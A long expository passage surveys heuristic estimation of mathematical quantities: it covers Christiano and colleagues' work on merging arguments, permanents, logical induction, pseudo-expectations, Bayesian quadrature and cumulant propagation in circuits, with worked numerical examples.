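With four variables, let Alice's estimate be C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ and Bob's be C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃. Each includes two pairings and they share one, so their correlation is 1/2 and least squares gives each a weight of 2/3. The merged estimate counts the shared pairing 4/3 times and each of the others 2/3 times. Its mean squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for either estimate alone. Someone who knew the individual terms could get the exact answer by adding the two estimates and subtracting C₁₃C₂₄, but like least squares, this requires knowing what the estimates have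 in common.

### Why the overlap is hard to count

Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the pairings shared by two of these partial sums is #P-hard. They did this by turning a logical formula into two partial sums that share as many pairings as the formula has solutions.

The formula has three-variable clauses, like those in Neyman's proof about keeping estimates between 0 and 1. For each appearance of a variable in a clause, the construction sets aside four Gaussian variables. These four can be paired up in three ways, and the construction uses one pairing to represent "true" and another to represent "false".

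The first partial sum consists of the pairings that make the same choice everywhere a logical variable appears. It therefore contains exactly one pairing for each assignment of true and false to the variables, whether or not the assignment is a solution. The second consists of the pairings that give each clause one of the seven combinations, out of eight, that make it true, but a variable's value can differ between clauses. A pairing in both sums is consistent and makes every clause true, so it corresponds to a solution.

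For example, the formula "(x or y or z) and (not x or y or z)" needs 24 Gaussian variables. The first partial sum has 2³ = 8 pairings and the second has 7² = 49. They share six pairings, because six of the eight assignments make both clauses true. We can find this number by checking all eight assignments. A formula with hundreds of variables has too many assignments to check, but both partial sums are still easy to compute.

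The theorem excludes a fast way of finding the exact least-squares weights, but leaves open whether some other kind of merge is accurate. Christiano and colleagues make two conjectures, both unproven, that none is. The first is that no polynomial-time algorithm can take any two of these partial sums and produce a fast estimator that has the right average, is self-accurate, and is accurate with respect to both. The second, which is stronger, is that no polynomial-time heuristic estimator can be self-accurate and accurate for all such partial sums, even if each argument comes with advice about how to merge it. They reason that an estimator would need advice about every pair of arguments, and the advice attached to one argument can't cover all the others.

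The pairs of arguments in the proof are also built to be difficult. Arguments that people actually propose might overlap in simpler ways, but a requirement on G must hold for any arguments it receives.

### An approximate merge

Even when the overlap is infeasible to count exactly, we can often estimate it by drawing random pairings from one partial sum and checking what fraction of them belong to the other. Each draw and check is fast. Christiano and colleagues estimate all the correlations this way, then apply least squares using the estimated values.

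The result is only approximately accurate. An estimator f is accurate for a predictor X to within ε if adding the best multiple of X would change f by no more than a fraction ε of f's typical size. The estimator must also be approximately self-accurate, because otherwise it could meet this definition by returning random noise so large that any correction would be small in comparison.

Their algorithm meets this standard with any desired probability below 1, but its running time depends on how nearly the estimates duplicate one another. For two estimates with correlation ρ, the bound on the number of samples grows like 1/(1 − ρ)⁴, so raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the bound by 10,000. If two estimates each include exponentially many pairings and differ by only one pairing, the algorithm takes exponential time.

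Near-duplicates are a problem because least squares may give them very large weights of opposite sign to use the small difference between them, which magnifies any error in the estimated correlation. A variant called ridge regression penalises large weights. Christiano and colleagues believe it would run fast enough in every case, but its estimates would not always be self-accurate. They left open whether any algorithm can do both, and expected that any such algorithm would not be simple.

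### Three estimates of a permanent

In the Gaussian problem, the right way to merge the arguments is clear but takes a lot of computation. In the other case study, on the permanent of a matrix, it is unclear whether we even want an accurate merge.

The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), this gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts some of them. Determinants are easy to compute, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing permanents is #P-hard, even if every entry is 0 or 1.

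An n × n matrix has n! ways to pick n entries with one in each row and column. The permanent is the sum of the products of the entries in each pick, so it equals n! times the average product. Three presumptions of independence give three estimates of that average.

- The row estimate treats the column picked in each row as independent of the others, so the average product becomes the product of the row averages. Here that gives 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5.
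- The column estimate does the same with the column averages, and gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
- The whole-matrix estimate treats both the rows and the columns of the n picks as independent, so every pick contributes the average of all the entries. This gives 2 × 2.5² = 12.5.

For the least-squares merge, Christiano and colleagues use n × n matrices whose entries are independent standard normal draws. The permanents of these matrices are hard to estimate well by any method. *The hardness of quantum spin dynamics* (2023) discusses a conjecture, based on work by Aaronson and Arkhipov, that for most such matrices it is #P-hard even to estimate the square of the permanent to within a small fraction of its average value, n!.

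The correlation between the row and column estimates over this distribution is n!/nⁿ, which is 1/2 for n = 2. The merged estimate is therefore 2/3 × (10.5 + 12) = 15, which is much further from 10 than either estimate alone.

The weights are right for the distribution they were derived from. For 2 × 2 matrices with standard normal entries, merging lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 2/3. Their entries average zero, so the default estimate of the permanent is also zero. Two positive estimates then give partly separate reasons to raise that estimate. When every entry is positive, both estimates are large because the entries are large, and adding them counts the size of the entries twice.

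Including the whole-matrix estimate helps. For n = 2, the least-squares merge of all three works out as

row + column − matrix + 0.5,

which lowers the mean squared error over the distribution to 1/2. For our matrix it gives 10.5, close to the true value. But for the matrix with rows (20, 1) and (1, 1), whose permanent is 21, it gives −23.6.

### Adding corrections or multiplying them

A one-line proof shows that a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. An estimator that respects proofs should therefore accept an argument that rules out negative estimates for all such matrices. Christiano and colleagues found no natural way to add this requirement to the least-squares merge while keeping it accurate. An artificial method might work, such as returning a fixed constant for every matrix without negative entries and adjusting the weights for all the others. But the estimator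 would then ignore the row, column and matrix arguments for matrices without negative entries, where those arguments are most useful.

For matrices without negative entries they do have a natural merge, and it has the same form as the one for Hamiltonian cycles:

row × column ÷ matrix.

For our first matrix this is 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 = 10.08. The reasoning is also the same. The whole-matrix estimate leaves out the rule that the picks must come from different rows. Multiplying by row/matrix corrects for this, and multiplying by column/matrix does the same for columns. If every entry is 0 or 1, the formula follows from presuming that, among sets of picks where every entry is 1, having all different rows is unrelated to having all different columns.

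The second matrix shows how the two merges differ. Its whole-matrix estimate is about 66, while the row and column estimates are both 21. Each correction therefore lowers the estimate by 45, or multiplies it by about 0.32. Subtracting 45 twice gives a negative estimate, which is impossible, whereas multiplying by 0.32 twice gives about 6.7, which is possible.

| Estimate | Rows (1, 2), (3, 4) | Rows (20, 1), (1, 1) |
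|---|---|---|
| True permanent | 10 | 21 |
| Row | 10.5 | 21 |
| Column | 12 | 21 |
| Whole matrix | 12.5 | 66.1 |
| Least squares, row and column | 15 | 28 |
| Least squares, all three | 10.5 | −23.6 |
| Row × column ÷ matrix | 10.08 | 6.7 |
| Row × column ÷ distinct entries | 10.8 | 21 |

The 6.7 is still far too low, for the same reason the merge failed on the graph with one heavy arrow. The whole-matrix estimate allows the same entry to be picked more than once, and here picking the 20 twice accounts for most of the estimate. The last row of the table replaces it with an estimate based only on sets of distinct entries. The result is exactly right for the second matrix but slightly worse than before for the first.

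The multiplicative merge isn't accurate in the technical sense. Over matrices of 0s and 1s, it doesn't have the right average and isn't self-accurate, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which it has the right average. Using distinct entries brings it closer to self-accuracy but doesn't achieve it. The merge also fails for matrices with negative entries, because it divides by the whole-matrix estimate, which can then be zero.

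Least squares would probably have chosen better weights if it had been fitted over positive matrices instead of matrices with standard normal entries, but it would still add and subtract multiples of the three estimates. The accuracy requirement tests whether adding a multiple of some predictor would improve an estimate, and Christiano and colleagues see its poor fit with estimates that multiply corrections together as an important limitation. They object that it rules out the only merge for positive matrices that they could justify by reasoning about the problem. The permanent study doesn't prove that accuracy and respect for proofs are incompatible, since an artificial estimator might satisfy both.

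## Other ways to put numbers on undecided mathematical claims

A heuristic estimator has to merge whatever arguments it receives, and nobody has a general way to do this. Other researchers have assigned probabilities to mathematical claims with methods that don't take arguments as input.

### A probability for every sentence

One approach gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what makes such an assignment coherent, or internally consistent. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors state two conditions of this kind in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). If μ(φ) is the probability of the sentence φ, then:

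1. μ(φ) = 1 whenever φ is valid, meaning true however we interpret its symbols.
2. μ(φ or ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ) whenever φ and ψ can't both be true.

It follows that a sentence can't be more probable than anything it implies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic therefore has no uncertainty about any digit of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms, so the reasoner must be certain of it too.

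In 2004 Gaifman proposed a way around this for reasoners with limited resources. He required coherence only within a restricted set of sentences the reasoner is working with. The reasoner can then be unsure of the digit, because the calculation that settles it uses sentences outside the set.

Coherence also doesn't determine what the probabilities of undecided sentences should be. In 2012, Abram Demski proposed setting them by generating a theory at random. We start from the axioms and draw sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keep each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. No program can always tell whether sentences contradict each other, but a program can keep searching for contradictions and correct its probabilities as it finds them. These probabilities become coherent in the limit.

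Under this procedure, either the twin prime conjecture or its negation enters the theory first, directly or because other random sentences imply it. The procedure does not multiply one density of primes by another.

Hutter and his co-authors also wanted probabilities to generalise from examples. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. As a reasoner checks more even numbers without finding an exception, her probability for the conjecture should approach 1. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate an assignment of probabilities that generalises in this way, is at least weakly coherent, and never gives an extreme probability to a sentence that nobody can prove or disprove.

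### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up that kind of generalisation and kept the other properties. Their method, logical induction, takes as input a slow process that publishes theorems day by day. On day n, for example, the process might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The method outputs prices for sentences and revises them daily. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent.

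A trader is a program that takes the day and the history of prices and decides what to buy and sell. It is efficient if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means compatible with the theorems published so far. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

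Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked only $4.50 before that day. From then on, every share it has bought or will buy is worth $1, so these prices fail the criterion because the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

The criterion is a weaker form of an older standard. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. By that standard, a bookmaker who knows a single digit of π that you don't can take your money, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against strategies that an efficient program can produce.

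They prove that a program can compute such prices. On day n, the program takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficient trader, and runs copies of each with different limits on their losses. It merges all their orders into one, giving less weight to later traders and larger limits, then searches for prices at which the merged order can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The merged trader therefore gains at most a dollar over all days, so it can't exploit the market. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

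The search works only if traders react gradually to prices. For example, a trader might buy a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents, and sell it otherwise. That trader trades at every price. If its orders changed continuously with the price, they would have to be zero at some price between buying and selling.

In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson describes the method as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures". One question it addresses is what probability to give a claim about an extremely distant digit of π. Suppose each claim in a sequence is that a particular digit is a 7, and the positions grow so fast that nobody can calculate the digit in the nth claim by day n. Suppose also that no efficient strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out claims for which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.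 Then the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each claim, collect 15 cents and pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share.

In the limit, today's price for a claim in this kind of market is also close to the market's expectation of its later price, so the expected change in price is close to zero. Christiano and colleagues wanted this property for G but couldn't formalise it satisfactorily.

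All these guarantees concern the long run, so the market still satisfies the criterion if someone sets every price to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long the learning takes, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

### Beliefs for an observer with limited time

Probabilities can also describe what an observer should believe if she can do only certain kinds of calculation. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of a large network in which someone has hidden a group of points all connected to each other. If the group is large enough, the network determines which points belong to it, so an observer with unlimited time would give each point a probability of belonging of either 0 or 1. An observer who can't find the group should give intermediate probabilities, somewhat higher for points with more connections.

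Barak interprets a pseudo-expectation as the beliefs of such an observer. A pseudo-expectation assigns a number to every polynomial in the unknowns, up to some chosen degree. It must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, and never assign a negative number to the square of a polynomial if that square is within the chosen degree. Real expectations have these properties, but so do some assignments that don't come from any probability distribution.

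For example, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 or −1. At least two of them must match, so the sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is either 3 or −1. The three products therefore can't all average less than −1/3. But a pseudo-expectation of degree 2 can assign −1/2 to each product, 0 to each variable and 1 to each variable's square. The square of ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃ + d then gets the value

½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²] + d²,

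which is never negative. An observer limited to degree 2 would find nothing wrong with these beliefs.

The problem appears at degree 4. Let s = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. This is always 0 or 4, so s² = 4s. Under the beliefs, the value of s is −1/2, so the value of s² is −2, which is impossible because a square cannot be negative.

Pseudo-expectations are linear, and they assign a nonnegative value to any quantity that can be written as a sum of squares within the chosen degree. But many different pseudo-expectations can meet these conditions, and someone who notices a relevant fact that needs a higher degree can't simply add it as an argument.

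Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, compares estimators by their accuracy instead. An estimator is optimal for a given distribution of problems if no other polynomial-time estimator has an appreciably smaller mean squared error over it. Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some settings and behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

Suppose each problem is a product N of two large random primes, and the question is whether both primes end in the same digit. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the answer is yes a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1/4 gives a mean squared error of 0.1875. But if N ends in 3 or 7, the primes can't end in the same digit, and if N ends in 1 or 9, they do so half the time. Guessing 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second lowers the error to 0.125. Factoring N would give the exact answer, but nobody knows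 a fast way to factor large N. When N ends in 1 or 9, the question amounts to whether 5 is a square modulo N, and cryptographers believe that even this is infeasible to answer. If so, guessing 0 or 1/2 is about the best an efficient estimator can do.

No quick correction can appreciably improve an optimal estimator, so it is approximately accurate with respect to every efficient predictor. Multiaccuracy usually covers far fewer predictors.

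The weakness is again the choice of distribution. If the distribution contains only the twin prime conjecture, the optimal estimator is a program that always prints 1 if the conjecture is true, or always prints 0 if it is false. The definition is informative only when the claim belongs to a large family, and someone has to choose that family.

### Treating an integral as unknown

Numerical analysts similarly assign probabilities to the possible values of quantities such as integrals. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, trace this approach to work by Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s, and *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) credits its philosophical foundations to Larkin, Kadane, Diaconis and O'Hagan. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami justify it in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015) on the grounds that probability can express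 missing information as well as randomness, so it applies to a fixed number that a computer hasn't finished calculating.

The version for integrals is called Bayesian quadrature. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions the integrand might be. It then evaluates the integrand at a few points and discards the functions that don't match those values. The remaining functions give a distribution for the integral, with an average and a spread.

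One example is the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1, which equals π/4, or about 0.7854. The prior can be Brownian motion, which Persi Diaconis used in 1988. Under this prior the function is a continuous but very jagged curve. Its changes over separate intervals are independent, with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval.

At x = 0, 1/2 and 1, the integrand equals 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Between two known points, the curves that fit average out to a straight line. The estimate is therefore the area under the straight lines that join the points, which is the trapezium rule from school:

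½ × (1 + 0.8)/2 + ½ × (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.775.

Each strip of width h adds h³/12 to the variance, so two strips of width 1/2 give 2 × (1/8)/12 = 1/48. The method's predicted typical error is the square root of this, about 0.144.

| Strips | Estimate | Predicted typical error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7750 | 0.144 | 0.0104 |
| 4 | 0.7828 | 0.072 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.7847 | 0.036 | 0.0007 |

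Doubling the number of strips halves the predicted error but divides the actual error by four. The predicted error is too large because the prior favours jagged curves and this one is smooth. A prior that favoured smooth functions would do better here and worse on a jagged integrand, so the quality of the answer depends on the choice of prior.

*Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) gives general conditions under which such methods are well defined, and extends them to chains of several calculations. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes the same procedure for differential equations, placing the prior on the unknown solution.

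Someone who recognises 1/(1 + x²) as the derivative of the arctangent can immediately write down its integral from 0 to 1 as π/4. Bayesian quadrature can't use this argument once the prior is fixed, because its estimate then depends only on the function's values, not its formula.

### Induction and deduction

Christiano and colleagues define inductive reasoning as inferring unseen cases from seen ones, and they want heuristic arguments to be deductive instead. They explain the difference by analogy with cause and effect. Clouds cause rain, and rain causes wet streets. We reason forwards when we see clouds and estimate the chance of wet streets, and backwards when we see wet streets and infer rain.

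A circuit's design determines its outputs in a similar way. If sampling 1,000 random inputs gives an output of 1 every time, some feature of the design probably causes this, but the sample doesn't identify it. To make a deductive estimate, we instead look for such features in the design and work out what they imply.

Christiano and colleagues reject the idea that randomness is the real difference. If one chose the 1,000 inputs with a fixed, complicated formula, the method would be deterministic, but its results would be just as good and just as uninformative about the design.

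Scrambling the circuit is a better test. Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand how it works. Such scrambling doesn't affect a sampling estimate, which uses only the outputs. But an efficient method of proving that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to undo the scrambling.

Inductive and deductive reasoners also respond differently to the same evidence. As in the Liouville example, a deductive estimator given a few terms of an enormous sum corrects its estimate for those terms only. An inductive reasoner also revises her estimate of the remaining terms, by an amount that depends on how many examples she has already seen. She also needs to know how the terms were chosen, because terms picked for their size are weak evidence about the rest.

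Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "deductive", and their definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't exclude sampling. They also concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on 1,000 sampled inputs is much more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always outputs 1, because no overlooked consideration can undermine the sample. They expect realistic reasoning to start with a deductive estimate and correct it with observations. They focus on deduction because they think it is simpler and that researchers have done less to formalise it, and because they want to know why a result holds.

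### Would an inductive reasoner accept the twin prime argument?

Christiano and colleagues claim that existing systems for assigning probabilities to sentences would not raise the probability of the twin prime conjecture when they encountered the usual heuristic argument for it. They add that such systems would eventually learn to rely on arguments of this kind, after the arguments had produced good predictions.

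For logical induction, the first claim seems right. Most of the argument consists of theorems, such as the prime number theorem, which the deductive process will eventually output. But these theorems are compatible with there being only finitely many twin primes. The conclusion depends on the presumption of independence, which isn't a theorem. So the criterion doesn't require the price of the conjecture to rise, though it permits a rise because it allows any prices on any finite number of days.

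The second claim is also right for statements that somebody can eventually check. Let the nth statement be that the number of twin prime pairs below 2ⁿ is within 1 per cent of the Hardy–Littlewood integral. A program can write these statements down quickly, but the number of steps needed to check the nth by counting grows exponentially with n. If Hardy and Littlewood were right, all the statements from some point on are true, and counting would prove each of them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever a fast program generates a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. For large n, the statement that the integral is accurate to within 1 per cent would therefore trade near $1 long before anyone could finish the counting.

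They compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. But this trust comes from the record of successes, so the same theorem would apply to a true pattern that no heuristic argument supports.

The conjecture itself is harder for the market to price, because no finite count can show that there are infinitely many twin primes. If a proof exists, the price will approach $1. If the axioms can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture, the price will settle strictly between $0 and $1, but the criterion doesn't determine where. A long record of accurate counts doesn't guarantee a high price. The heuristic argument instead gives the conjecture a probability of exactly 1, subject to revision. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a good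 reasoner should always reserve some probability for a sentence being true "just because".

Trusting a good record can also lead to a wrong prediction. The heuristic prediction of a few rare solutions is usually right, so a reasoner who had learned to trust it would have expected a³ + b³ = c³ to have a solution. G is supposed to abandon that prediction as soon as it receives the argument based on the identity for cubes, however often similar predictions have been right.

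Christiano and colleagues accept that people came to trust heuristic arguments inductively, by seeing them work. A neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might learn the same way and become a good heuristic estimator. They want to know what rules such a network would have learned.

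## Estimating a computation by tracking averages and correlations

Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for such rules in the simple setting of Boolean circuits. As in Neyman's thesis, the task is to estimate p(C), the fraction of inputs on which a circuit C outputs 1. Besides AND and OR, the gates include XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

For some arguments about circuits, it is fairly clear what a good estimator should output. Suppose π₁ proves that C outputs 1 exactly when k intermediate bits are all 1, and each bit is 1 half the time and has no apparent relation to the others. Then G(p(C) | π₁) should be about 2⁻ᵏ. If π₂ proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, only k − 1 separate conditions remain, so the estimate should double.

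Christiano and colleagues compare this task to propositional logic, where the question is whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables, rather than how often it is true. Propositional logic is a stepping stone to richer logics that can express statements about all numbers, and they hope circuits can play the same role for heuristic arguments. They doubt that anyone can produce coherent estimates for the statements in a complex mathematical argument if nobody can do so for circuits.

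### Treating every gate as independent

The simplest algorithm goes through the circuit in order and stores one number for each bit, the estimated chance that it is 1. Each input bit gets 1/2. If the two inputs of a gate have chances p and q, and we presume they are independent, the gate's own chance is:

- pq for AND
- 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) for OR
- p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q for XOR.

The circuit below has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃. It computes the same function as an example in the 2022 paper, and the algorithm gives the same final estimate for both.

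| Bit | Definition | Estimated chance of 1 | True chance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b | z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| d | a AND b | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| e | b AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output | d XOR e | 30/64 | 16/64 |

The algorithm's estimates are correct for every gate except the last, the XOR of d and e, where its estimate is too high. XOR outputs 1 only when its inputs differ, and d and e are equal more often than independent bits would be, because both are 0 whenever b is 0. They are both 1 on two of the eight possible inputs, or 16/64 of the time, whereas the algorithm in effect assumes 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64.

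A shared input doesn't always cause an error. The bits a and b both depend on z₁, but b also depends on z₃, which makes it equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever z₁ and z₂ are. So a and b are independent, and the estimate for d is correct. An estimator must therefore account for how strongly two bits are related, not only whether they share an input. For d and e, the covariance is 16/64 − 9/64 = 7/64. Including it lowers the estimate for the output by twice that amount, to the correct 16/64.

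### Cumulants

For any two quantities,

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero. For three quantities, the formula has five terms:

E[XYZ] = E[X]·E[Y]·E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)·E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)·E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)·E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term, κ(X, Y, Z), is the joint cumulant of the three quantities. It is the part of the average that the means and covariances don't account for.

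This remainder can be large even when every pair of variables is independent. Let X and Y be independent coin flips, scored +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. All three means are zero, and each pair is independent, so the covariances are zero too. But XYZ = X²Y², which is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1.

For more variables, we list every way of dividing them into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each division, and add up the products. The cumulant of a single variable is its mean, and the cumulant of a pair is its covariance. There are five ways to divide three variables, one for each term above, and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

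If some variables in a set are independent of all the rest, the set's joint cumulant is zero. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose zero as the default guess for any cumulant we know nothing about. For two variables, this is the presumption of independence. For three, it lets us use the covariances we know while presuming no further relation among all three.

In a joint Gaussian distribution, every cumulant of three or more variables is zero. So keeping the known means and covariances and setting the other cumulants to zero amounts to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian. If the means are also zero, only the ways of dividing the variables into pairs contribute to the expected product, which gives the formula Isserlis proved for products of Gaussian variables.

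### Adding covariances to the calculation

Cumulants are easiest to use in an arithmetic circuit, which adds and multiplies real numbers instead of combining bits. Christiano and colleagues try to estimate the circuit's average output when its inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation is the counterpart of the independent-gates algorithm. It estimates the mean of every node in the circuit, where a node is an input, a constant or a gate. At an addition gate it adds the means of the gate's inputs, and at a multiplication gate it multiplies them. Addition introduces no error, but multiplication can. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian input, the method estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true mean is 1.

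Covariance propagation also stores the variance of every node and the covariance of every pair. Write μᵢ for the mean of node xᵢ, and σᵢⱼ for the covariance of xᵢ and xⱼ, so that σᵢᵢ is a variance. At an addition gate, means and covariances both add. At a multiplication gate xₖ = xᵢxⱼ, the updates are

μₖ = μᵢμⱼ + σᵢⱼ

σₖₗ = μⱼσᵢₗ + μᵢσⱼₗ for each earlier node xₗ

σₖₖ = σᵢᵢσⱼⱼ + σᵢⱼ² + 2σᵢⱼμᵢμⱼ + σᵢᵢμⱼ² + σⱼⱼμᵢ².

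The rule for the mean is exact if the stored numbers are exact. Exact versions of the other two rules would need relations among three or more nodes, which the method doesn't store, so these rules assume that the nodes are jointly Gaussian.

In the product (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the factors have means 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the product's mean as 0. But both factors contain z₂, which has variance 1, and the constant 1 and the unrelated z₁ don't affect the covariance. The factors therefore have covariance 1, and adding this to the product of their means gives the correct estimate, 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

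The method also works for Z² × Z², where Z is a standard Gaussian. The two factors are the same quantity, so their covariance is the variance of Z². The last update rule gives this variance as 1 × 1 + 1² = 2, since the other terms vanish when the mean of Z is zero. The average of Z² is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 1 + 2 = 3, which is the exact average of Z⁴. Assuming the factors were independent would omit the covariance and give an estimate of 1.

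The result is exact because Z is Gaussian. But Z² is not Gaussian, since it is never negative and occasionally very large. If we square Z⁴ to get Z⁸, the method treats Z² as Gaussian and estimates the variance of Z⁴ as 16, when it is actually 96. It therefore estimates the average of Z⁸ as 3² + 16 = 25, but the true value is 105.

### Arguments as lists of what to track

Cumulant propagation extends the method to relations among any number of nodes. An argument is now a list of groups of nodes whose cumulants the estimator should calculate, and the estimator treats all other cumulants as zero. Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper, described heuristic arguments in an interview with Filan (2023) as lists of ways in which the presumption of independence is false. Such a list is a form of advice about which relations matter, but the estimator calculates their size from the circuit.

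The estimator starts with groups of early nodes and works forwards. To calculate the cumulant of a group, it applies one of four rules, depending on the latest node in the group, xₖ.

1. If xₖ is a constant, its mean is that constant, and any larger group that contains it has cumulant zero.
2. If xₖ is an input, its variance is 1, and every other cumulant in which it is the latest node is zero.
3. If xₖ = xᵢ + xⱼ, put xᵢ in place of xₖ, then put xⱼ in place of xₖ, and add the two cumulants.
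4. If xₖ = xᵢxⱼ, put both xᵢ and xⱼ in place of xₖ and take the cumulant of this larger group. Then consider every way of sharing out the group's other members between xᵢ and xⱼ. For each way, multiply the cumulants of the two resulting groups, and add the product to the total.

The mean of a product has no other members to divide between xᵢ and xⱼ, so the fourth rule gives κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + κ(xᵢ)·κ(xⱼ), the covariance plus the product of the means.

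Now let w = Z² and v = w², so v = Z⁴. We want the average of v. Each row of the table adds one item to the list.

| Added to the list | Value calculated for it | Estimate for Z⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Means of Z, w and v | 0, 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Variance of Z | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of w | 0 | 1 |
| Joint cumulant of w, Z and Z | 2 | 3 |

In the third row, the estimator tries to calculate the variance of w with the fourth rule, which gives κ(Z, Z, w) + 2κ(Z)·κ(Z, w). The mean of Z is zero, so the result depends entirely on κ(Z, Z, w). This isn't on the list yet, so the estimator treats it as zero and gets a variance of 0. Once someone adds it, the fourth rule gives κ(w, Z, Z) = 2, the variance of w becomes 2, and the estimate rises to 3. (Covariance propagation didn't need this extra item because its variance rule already includes the calculation.)

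Suppose Alice's argument is to track the variance of w and Bob's is to track the joint cumulant of w, Z and Z. Given the first two rows, either argument alone leaves the estimate at 1, but together they raise it to 3. No average of the two separate estimates could give 3. The estimator merges the arguments by combining their lists, so repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change the estimate.

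The length of the list determines the running time. Mean propagation takes about one step per node, while covariance propagation takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. A circuit with 1,000 nodes has about 500,000 pairs, counting each node paired with itself, and about 167 million groups of three. If the list contains only selected pairs, the running time is proportional to the number of gates plus the number of pairs. For larger groups, the fourth rule as written involves exponentially many ways of dividing up the members, but Christiano and colleagues say that skipping the zero terms reduces the total running time to roughly the square of the list's length. Tracking a short list of well-chosen large groups can therefore be feasible in circuits where tracking all groups of that size would take exponential time.

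Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found that it often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation. They say that tracking higher cumulants continued to improve the estimates, but they published no measurements. They also had no proof that the method is better than nothing, and it is easy to construct circuits for which it does worse than always guessing 0.

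### Impossible estimates

Suppose A, B and C are three events with probability 1/3 each, and no two of them can happen together. Score each event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Every product of two scores is always 0, so each covariance is 0 − 1/3 × 1/3 = −1/9. If we track only means and covariances, the estimated chance that all three happen is

(1/3)³ + 3 × (−1/9 × 1/3) = 1/27 − 3/27 = −2/27.

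The true probability is 0, and a probability can't be negative. Ignoring the covariances would have given 1/27, which is closer. The covariances are correctly negative, since the events tend to exclude one another. But the formula subtracts a separate correction for each of the three pairs, and together the corrections exceed the 1/27 they are subtracted from. The estimator set the joint cumulant to zero, but its true value is 2/27.

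Rewriting a Boolean circuit as an arithmetic one can produce the same kind of error. If bits are the numbers 0 and 1, then x AND y is xy, and x XOR y is x + y − 2xy, so an estimator can apply cumulant propagation to the circuit, given the right cumulants for the input bits. Christiano and colleagues report that the resulting estimates often fall below 0 or above 1.

They think this problem is closely related to negative estimates for squares. For a single bit x, x² = x, so a negative estimate for x is also a negative estimate for a square.

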